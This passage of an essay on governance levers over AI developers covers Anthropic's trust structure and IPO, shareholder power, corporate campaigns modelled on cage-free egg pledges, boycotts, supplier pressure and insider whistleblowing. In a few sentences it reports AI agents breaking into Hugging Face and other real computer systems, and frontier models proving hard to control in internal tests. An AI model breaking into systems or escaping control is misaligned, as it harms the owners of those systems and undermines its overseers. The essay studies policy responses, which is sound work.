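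The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. The Trust therefore went several months without the majority it was entitled to.

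Much depends on who the trustees are. In October they were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The founders helped select the original trustees, and trustees now choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its members know about public health, war, finance and science, all of which AI may affect, but they may have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them when a model is dangerous.

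Choosing directors gives the Trust some influence over safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two of its choices, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees also have a direct say over a model in one situation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. That is close to the argument Anthropic used when it dropped its pledge to pause, so the Trust has a veto where competition is most likely to distort the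 company's judgement. However, the veto comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after only consulting the Trust.

Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they need at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the founders' special share or any that trustees own. They must have held that stake for a year beforehand and must keep it until the case ends. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, the stake would cost roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting these conditions, but they are also the parties most likely to have broken it.

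The balance of power would shift if the founders left. Their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their joint company. The Trust would then have by far the most power in board elections, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the founders stay but a majority of them cannot agree how to vote, their 50.1% of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the votes of ordinary shares, and public investors would briefly have real power.

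### Shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta

No trust or foundation appoints directors at Alphabet or Meta. Shareholders who want more attention to safety can put a proposal to the annual meeting, usually asking the company to publish a report. Most such proposals are only requests, so the board may ignore them even if they pass.

Shareholder proposals that the founders oppose do not pass at Meta or Alphabet. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the votes at Alphabet. If every other shareholder at Meta supported a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed, it would get about 39% and fail. In 2024 shareholders at both companies voted on a request for a report on how generative AI could spread false information, and it received about a sixth of the votes at each. At Meta that is more than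 two-fifths of the votes Zuckerberg did not control, so the proposal was much more popular among other shareholders than in the overall vote. Their support could do no more than embarrass the company.

Shareholders have more influence over a company without a controlling founder. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board by persuading the largest investment funds that the company had planned badly for a world using less oil. Shareholders could try a similar campaign at Microsoft and Amazon, where each share carries one vote, but at Meta they would need Zuckerberg's support.

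Meta's arrangement also shows the limits of trying to change who controls a company. OpenAI had to make concessions to the attorneys general because it wanted them not to oppose its restructuring, and Anthropic's founders set up the Trust voluntarily. Zuckerberg needs no such permission and hasn't volunteered to share control, and outsiders cannot take his votes from him without a new law.

### Money, staff and computing power

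After OpenAI's crisis, Tallarita doubted that unusual corporate structures could keep out the profit motive. A company can deny its investors a vote, but it still needs their money, and it needs employees whose pay depends largely on the value of its shares. In November 2026, he and Frazier discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

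The companies' conduct gives some support to his doubts. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. She concludes that, despite their different structures, "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. If she is right, structure has made little difference so far. But three companies are a small sample, and all three were raising or spending enormous sums in a growing market, so few of their decisions forced a choice between making a large profit and avoiding a clear danger.

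Suppliers can influence Anthropic through their contracts rather than through votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, without general voting rights. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A supplier that tightened those terms could put more pressure on Anthropic than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used its contract this way. It is also unclear whether a supplier would press for caution, since suppliers earn more when Anthropic uses more computing power.

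Defenders of formal control can answer that all this describes ordinary times, when directors, staff and investors mostly agree with the chief executive and the board's unused powers look worthless. In a rare crisis, they can argue, it matters a great deal who has legal authority, because employees, banks and judges need to know whom to obey. This is a good answer, but OpenAI's board had the law on its side in such a crisis in 2023 and still lost. The attorneys general did better in 2025 because, besides having a legal right, they did not depend on OpenAI for money or staff, and OpenAI could not safely restructure without them.

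Sharma suggests that a board prepare for a crisis by deciding in advance who can order a pause, who can override it, and what happens to managers who ignore it. He also wants finance chiefs to work out before a launch what a 90-day delay would cost, so the board knows whether the company could afford to wait.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic could afford a delay of that length. Zinner reports that it raised about $117 billion from the share sale after costs, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. Ninety days of those commitments come to about $17 billion. The listing has therefore made a pause easier to survive, but a pause will become harder to survive if Anthropic keeps signing contracts on the assumption of rapid growth.

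The listing has also brought some discipline. In early October loops complained that the trust agreement was secret, and on 26 October Anthropic filed it publicly with the prospectus. Public investors can sue if the company misleads them about its risks. Shareholders also need far less stock to sue over the company's public purpose. When Anthropic was private, they needed 2% of the company, which would be about $35 billion of stock at today's value. Now $2 million of stock is enough, so a modest pension fund could sue. It would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible director could have struck the balance as Anthropic's did.

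Pressure to make a profit has grown too, although shareholders cannot vote the founders out. The prospectus states that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But a falling share price, which founders and employees would see every day, would make it harder to recruit staff and more expensive to raise money. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He reads it as presenting the use of AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic will lose to its rivals. However, Amodei proposed his speed limit on using AI to improve AI in the same month as the listing.

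Some of the people who might have resisted the pressure are growing distant from the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares reduces their personal stake in the share price, but the causes that receive the money will have a stake in it.

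Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about safety, but hardly at all for being unsafe. Meanwhile, if a careful company disappoints investors, its share price falls the same day. For now, the founders have enough votes and cash to ignore such a drop. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come if public benefit became costly. Anthropic has yet to report its first quarterly results as a listed company, and OpenAI has delayed its listing.

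## The case for campaigns, customers and suppliers

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote every other shareholder in Meta, but he cannot make anyone use its products or sell it chips. People who favour corporate campaigns believe that this dependence makes a company give in to organised pressure on its sales, reputation or supplies, often years before any law requires it to. They also believe that a small group of campaigners can succeed if it picks the right target and demand. Where no law applies, S in the condition C < pS + R is zero, so the company complies when C < R. Campaigners therefore look for a demand that costs the company little and then try to make refusal expensive.

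### How a campaign works

Animal welfare groups developed the method to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They ask for one specific thing, such as buying only cage-free eggs by 2025, because a general promise to care about animals commits a company to nothing. The groups choose a company with a well-known brand, preferably one whose rivals have already agreed, and begin with private talks. If the talks fail, they turn to protests and bad publicity, which usually lead to a commitment, according to Mendez, Peacock and Butner. While one group pickets the company, another may offer to help it find suppliers. Once the company announces a pledge with a deadline, the groups move on to its competitors but keep checking its progress.

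Campaigners can ask a company for a promise before every detail is settled. Campaigners for slower-growing chickens did not know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds a certifier approved once a university had finished its research. An AI company could similarly promise to run tests that an independent body chooses later. It would be taking a larger risk than those companies did, because nobody could tell it what the tests would cost.

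### What happened to the egg pledges

By 2022 food companies had made more than 2,300 cage-free pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 80 animal protection groups that the Humane League set up, announced that companies had kept 88% of the pledges due by the end of 2021. Only about 1,120 pledges had fallen due by then, so the 88% leaves out more than half of all the pledges. This estimate takes 982 as the number of companies that had finished the change. The announcement, carried by Ethical Marketing News, also gives 982 as the number whose deadlines had passed, but the first reading must be right, because the breakdown by industry lists 231 manufacturers, and Food Processing reports that 231 out of 250 manufacturers had succeeded.

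The groups that won the pledges also counted how many were kept. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that they accept a company's public statements, confirmation from a supplier or an outside audit, which are not equally strong evidence. They also count companies instead of hens. When Betts (2025) announced a later result for the alliance, a reader pointed out that the rate would overstate progress if the largest egg buyers were breaking their promises. Still, the alliance publishes the failures, and its later figures are much less flattering.

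| Pledges | When counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2021 | 2022 | 88% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 6% |

More than 1,000 companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline. Companies had kept nearly all the earlier pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must be well below 64%. The American supermarket chain Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026). Unilever promised in 2018 to use only cage-free eggs worldwide. It has met that goal in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it now says it will drop the global target (LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners'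 press release). Protesters gathered outside its annual meeting and London headquarters in May 2026 (Food Manufacture's *Unilever's global cage-free egg U-turn* (2026)). Campaigners can therefore spend years collecting pledges before they find out how many of the harder ones companies will keep.

It is also hard to tell how much the campaigns caused. Faunalytics cites a 2018 review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, which found that many large companies made their pledges soon after campaigners had targeted them, and that no further pledges followed in periods without campaigns. But the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, and ten American states have restricted caged eggs, so some companies would have had to change anyway. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (2022) tries to separate the effect of pledges from that of laws, using data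 from 44 countries over 13 years. After allowing for legislation and bird flu, it links each additional pledge in a country to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges, according to Rethink Priorities. The plausible range is 0.01 to 0.06 points per pledge. One of the researchers worked for the Humane League's research arm, and a statistical link across countries cannot rule out every other cause. But the share of American hens outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, and it is hard to believe that the campaigns played no part.

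### When protests and boycotts hurt a company

Egg campaigns are a favourable case, because researchers studied them after they had become famous. Studies of protests in general give more modest results. Soule (2021) argues in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* that protests substantially reduce companies' sales, profits and share prices. Her evidence includes a 2007 study she wrote with Brayden King of 342 nationally reported protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. In the 26 trading days around a protest, the company's shares did about 1% worse than expected given how the rest of the market moved. The gap shrank to 0.4% when the researchers left out protests that coincided with other important news about the company.

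For a company worth as much as Anthropic, a 1% fall in value is about $17.5 billion. But shareholders bear that loss and may make it back within weeks, and the company does not have to pay anyone. Neither the size of a protest nor a call for a boycott clearly affected how far shares fell. Shares fell further when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers wrote about it at length. They fell less if the press had already covered the company heavily, probably because investors learned little new. Few companies get more coverage than OpenAI, so investors may learn nothing from a protest there that they had not already taken into account.

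*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reviews research finding that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Obscure boycotts presumably do worse. Many concessions also cost the company little. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement it considered racist, the company withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. King finds that boycotts work mainly through bad publicity and work best on companies whose reputations have recently declined. That suggests campaigners should act while a lawsuit or an accident is in the news, as OpenAI's opponents could have done throughout the autumn of 2026.

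### Why AI companies are harder to move

A restaurant that gives up caged eggs can buy from another farm and serve the same breakfast, but an AI developer has no supplier that can sell it an equally capable model that experts agree is safe. Cage-free housing costs American producers at least 8–19% more, but eggs are a small part of most menus and the restaurant knows roughly what it will pay. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a similar percentage to the computing used for the work it covers, but computing is one of the company's largest expenses. A developer that delays a model also risks permanently losing customers to a rival, and its leaders may see no upper limit to that loss.

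The Better Chicken Commitment suggests what happens when a demand affects a company's main product. It requires more space for the birds, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. Producing chicken this way costs 6–22% more, close to the increase for eggs, but companies had kept only 6% of the pledges due by 2025. The campaign is younger than the one for eggs, and its five requirements are harder to meet than one. But chicken is also the main product of many of these companies, and they resist the slower-growing breeds most.

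Campaigners can monitor five AI developers far more easily than 2,300 egg buyers. But if 12% of egg buyers break their word, the other 88% still spare millions of hens from cages, whereas one careless AI developer could cause the disaster that the others had tried to prevent. Egg campaigners could also start with the companies that were easiest to persuade and use them to embarrass the next. With only five targets, AI campaigners would soon reach the ones that refuse.

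Customers cannot see most of the benefit either. A shopper can read "cage-free" on a box of eggs, but a hotel guest doesn't know where the eggs in an omelette came from. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that interviews and purchasing data from the hotel industry point to regulation, not demand from guests, as the main reason hotels change. Testing an AI model for biological weapons risk is also invisible to customers. Someone who uses Claude to write emails gets the same emails whether or not Anthropic tested the model, and most of the people a pandemic would kill are not Anthropic's customers.

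### Campaigns against AI companies

PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful models, used a method similar to the egg campaigners' in June 2025. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a safety report only weeks later, despite the promises about transparency it had made in Seoul. PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians later supported its complaint in an open letter. The demand was specific and easy to meet, since Google only had to publish reports on time and say who had tested its models. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

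Other protesters have asked for much more. In September 2025 one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Hunger strikers outside DeepMind wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. This was a clever demand, because DeepMind would not have to stop until the others agreed to stop too. The strikes ended without a commitment from either company. PauseAI's largest protest up to that point, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, too few to threaten any company's sales.

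The largest consumer campaign, QuitGPT, had a different aim. It asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because of political donations by OpenAI's leadership and the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, and supporters demonstrated outside the company's headquarters on 3 March 2026 (FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026)). The organisers made leaving as easy as possible. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argued that great boycotts had succeeded because anyone could buy a different coffee or beer, and a ChatGPT user can switch to another chatbot in minutes.

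Many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude. Downloads of Claude quadrupled in ten days, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that the number of paying Claude subscribers more than doubled in the first months of the year. OpenAI kept the Pentagon contract but quickly added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott was only part of the reason, because OpenAI's own employees and the press had objected too.

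The sums were small for OpenAI. The campaign's website at one point showed 1.2 million participants, a figure that seems to include people who had only deleted the app or spread the word. Even if every one of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $288 million, or about two days of revenue at its November rate. To match the $2.2 billion that a two-month delay might cost Anthropic, about nine million subscribers would have to leave for a year. A boycott can reach such numbers only if its cause angers a great many people, and QuitGPT's causes were politics and war, not the safety testing of models.

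### Which dangers make people act

Campaigners have usually warned of human extinction, which appears to be one of the least effective ways to recruit people. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of the results, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

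Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People responded more strongly to harm that is already happening and to harm that falls on others, especially those they feel responsible for. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the results more convincing than a survey of intentions. However, signing a petition is much easier than joining a campaign.

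*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes another test, with 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children moved people most. The two studies differ on how strongly job losses move people, but in both, extinction moved them least. A campaign against a company needs many people for a long time, and warnings of extinction seem unlikely to attract them. Neither study shows that the danger is small or that campaigners should stop working on it.

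Campaigns can recruit people through the harms they care about, but those people may then ask for something other than safety. By one count, American communities opposed to data centres stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, a far larger cost than any protest outside an AI laboratory has imposed. But residents mostly object to noise and to the strain on their water and electricity. A company can meet those objections by building elsewhere or paying for its own power plant, without making its models any safer. Demands for outside testing or prompt reports of accidents are more likely to unite people recruited this way with safety campaigners, since a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about biological weapons could both use the results.

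### Business customers

Large customers have more influence than individuals because each one can take away a lot of revenue and has lawyers to write the contract. They already get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on business customers' data only if the customer agrees, while individual users have to opt out. But this protects the customer's own secrets, and a bank has less reason to pay for a safeguard that mainly benefits strangers. It may care more about the price. Google includes its Gemini chatbot in its office software, and The Information suggested that such bundles could lead businesses to cancel their subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude.

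In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults by King's College London (2026) and Responsible AI UK, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. A company with a reputation for protecting its users could appeal to these people, though the protection they want is for themselves.

Buyers have sometimes demanded changes that brought them no direct benefit. In 2009 about a hundred American universities stopped licensing their logos to Russell Athletic, a clothing maker owned by Fruit of the Loom, after it closed a factory in Honduras where the workers had formed a union. Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales, according to Soule, and it agreed to open a new factory and rehire the workers. Students had pushed the universities to act, and the universities could buy sweatshirts elsewhere at little cost. Universities, hospitals and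 city governments could similarly refuse to buy AI models from a developer that does not let outside evaluators test them. They would all need to set the same condition, because a developer can ignore a single university. In the most prominent dispute so far between a developer and a large customer, however, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the use of Anthropic's models.

### Chip makers and cloud providers

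Suppliers could do more than any customer. Nvidia designs most of the chips the largest developers depend on, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A developer that lost access to chips and data centres could not train its next model, however much money it had. In principle, a supplier could require a safety test before delivering the next batch.

A supplier that turned away a developer would lose sales, and the developer could look for another supplier. Several suppliers would also lose as investors, because they own shares in the developers, as Nvidia does in OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppliers that agreed to refuse a customer might also break competition law. Governments can remove these obstacles by binding all suppliers at once, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. But the pressure then comes from binding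 law, which suppliers carry out.

Technology suppliers have acted on their own when the customer mattered little to them. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Apple removed Parler from its app store and let it return months later, after it had improved its moderation. In AI, Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Both cases show that a supplier can impose a safety condition within days. But neither Amazon nor the payment companies gave up much revenue. A cloud provider that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would lose one of its biggest customers, and no chip maker or cloud provider has publicly cut off either company over safety.

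Microsoft came closest to having a formal say over one of the largest developers. It and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used the then-unreleased GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval.

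## The case for relying on insiders

The public learned of Microsoft's test in India from an insider, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who described it to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed it. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the test themselves, because the new model looked to users like another version of Bing.

People who favor relying on insiders point out that staff test models before the company announces them, so they often know of a danger months before anyone else. The best researchers are also hard to replace, so losing even a dozen of them over a matter of conscience hurts a company. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. And the public tends to believe a warning from someone who helped build the models and stood to get rich from them.

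A worried employee can argue for caution inside the company, join colleagues in threatening to leave, report the danger to the authorities, or go public. Resignations and bad publicity raise R in the condition C < pS + R, and a report to the authorities raises p. An employee who wins the argument inside the company changes what the decision-makers want.

### Staying to argue

Companies don't announce it when a researcher persuades a manager to allow another week of testing, so outsiders hear mostly about insiders' failures. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI never got the computing power the company had promised. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry,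 Warns of Global Crises*.

Safety researchers can also speed up the race without meaning to. In 2017 Leike, Paul Christiano and several colleagues published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They wanted to make AI do what people intend. Five years later the same method helped OpenAI turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, a product millions of people wanted to use.

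People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to work at the largest AI companies. Supporters argue that the company will fill the post anyway, and that it is better to have a careful person in it when a difficult decision arises. Opponents answer that talented staff make the company faster, that their presence makes it look responsible, and that well-paid people gradually come to share their employer's outlook. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, should stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The charity kept listing OpenAI's jobs in safety and security.

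That was a reasonable place to draw the line. A person who tests models for their ability to help build weapons does useful work even if she never changes an executive's mind. Someone hired to make models more capable adds to the danger unless he has real influence over how the company uses them, and few new employees do. In either case, the effect of taking the job depends on how this person differs from whoever would otherwise have got it, which nobody can observe.

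### Project Maven

Google's employees won the best-known victory for collective pressure. In 2017 the company agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms.

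The protest passes most of the tests of influence. Google annoyed an important customer and gave up a contract reportedly worth $9–15 million, which might have grown to $250 million a year, according to leaked emails. Even the larger amount was less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 revenue. Executives had wanted the work, so they probably wouldn't have given it up without the protest. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees changed what Google did without stopping the project.

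The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, until Google removed its list of ruled-out uses on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The pledge was not legally binding, and the employees who had won it had no say in its removal. Employees were also in a weaker position by then. Google's parent had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

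Maven had shown that a rival can take whatever work one company refuses, and in early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to overcome that weakness. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use and was reportedly negotiating with Google and OpenAI to take its place. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," the employees wrote in a joint letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI took the contract anyway, but it later added wording against domestic surveillance, partly because its staff had objected.

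Employees can also use their power against a board that is trying to restrain the company. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, which is the most effective threat of this kind so far.

### A letter the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The employees asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down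 yet.

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in a later count by the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Across the three companies that is about 4%, close to the share of Google's workforce that had signed the Maven letter. A substantial number of Meta employees also signed, but none from SpaceX did.

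Google's employees had written to Pichai to stop something he wanted. In 2026, by contrast, Dario Amodei signed the letter himself, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked nothing of their employers, so the companies could support them without giving anything up.

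Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with very different views of the danger sign.

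OpenAI paused some of its training in August but gave the break-in as the reason. The chief executives spoke about slowing down in September, and in November Amodei proposed an agency that could pace the frontier. Congress has not created one. The letter probably made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown in public, but several had signed it, so it is hard to say who was influencing whom. The letter may matter more among the staff. It gives an OpenAI researcher who thinks the race is too fast the names of hundreds of people at rival companies who want a way to slow it. They would need to find one another before they could threaten anything together.

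### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, though he risked losing shares he had already earned. They were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms, which also forbade signatories from mentioning that the agreement existed. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back shares they had earned.

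OpenAI kept the terms until a reporter published them, then dropped them within days, so the exposure almost certainly caused the change. It was an easy concession, though, and did not affect how the company built or tested its models, so its main value was that other people could now speak.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymously, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees of these companies "are among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as The Hill reported. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and for protection for people who go public after other channels have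 failed.

California's SB 53 now partly meets the request for an anonymous channel. It requires large developers to give their safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously within the company, and to send whoever makes a report monthly updates on the company's response. Governor Newsom signed the law fifteen months after the letter, and many other people had lobbied for it, so nobody can tell how much the letter's thirteen signatories contributed.

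### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

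In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

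Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he said this, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

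By the next day Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Sharma's letter in February had drawn about 7 million. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so the "more than 100 million people" in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) is probably too high, but the post was still very popular. Others had been saying much the same for years, as Lichtenberg points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Coxon's timing helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems.

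Coxon's finances made him more believable. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he had accused.

Coxon's post, however, revealed almost nothing that an investigator could follow up. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had revealed specific facts about Microsoft and OpenAI that those companies had to confirm or deny. Coxon's post was useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe, because many outsiders suspect that talk of extinction is a way to advertise powerful products.

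Politicians responded quickly, but it is very doubtful that Coxon brought three senators from opposite sides together behind one bill, as The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed. Only two days after the post, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, so they must have started negotiating before Coxon resigned.

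The resignation may still have helped keep the subject in the news. On 14 September, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen (2026)) described talks about making companies demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions. The next day, two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender (2026)). On 16 September, more than a dozen groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), asked the Senate for binding safety standards. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts", but also the summer's accidents.

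By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that his committee could not take one up before the November election. Despite a hundred million views, no bill got out of committee in the three weeks when public attention was greatest. Even less evidence connects Coxon with a change at the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some tests of their models before he resigned, as MPR News reported, and they did so because of the summer's break-ins.

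### Staff fears in November

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that the worry had spread among employees who had not resigned. Many at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult to control in internal tests. Some expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

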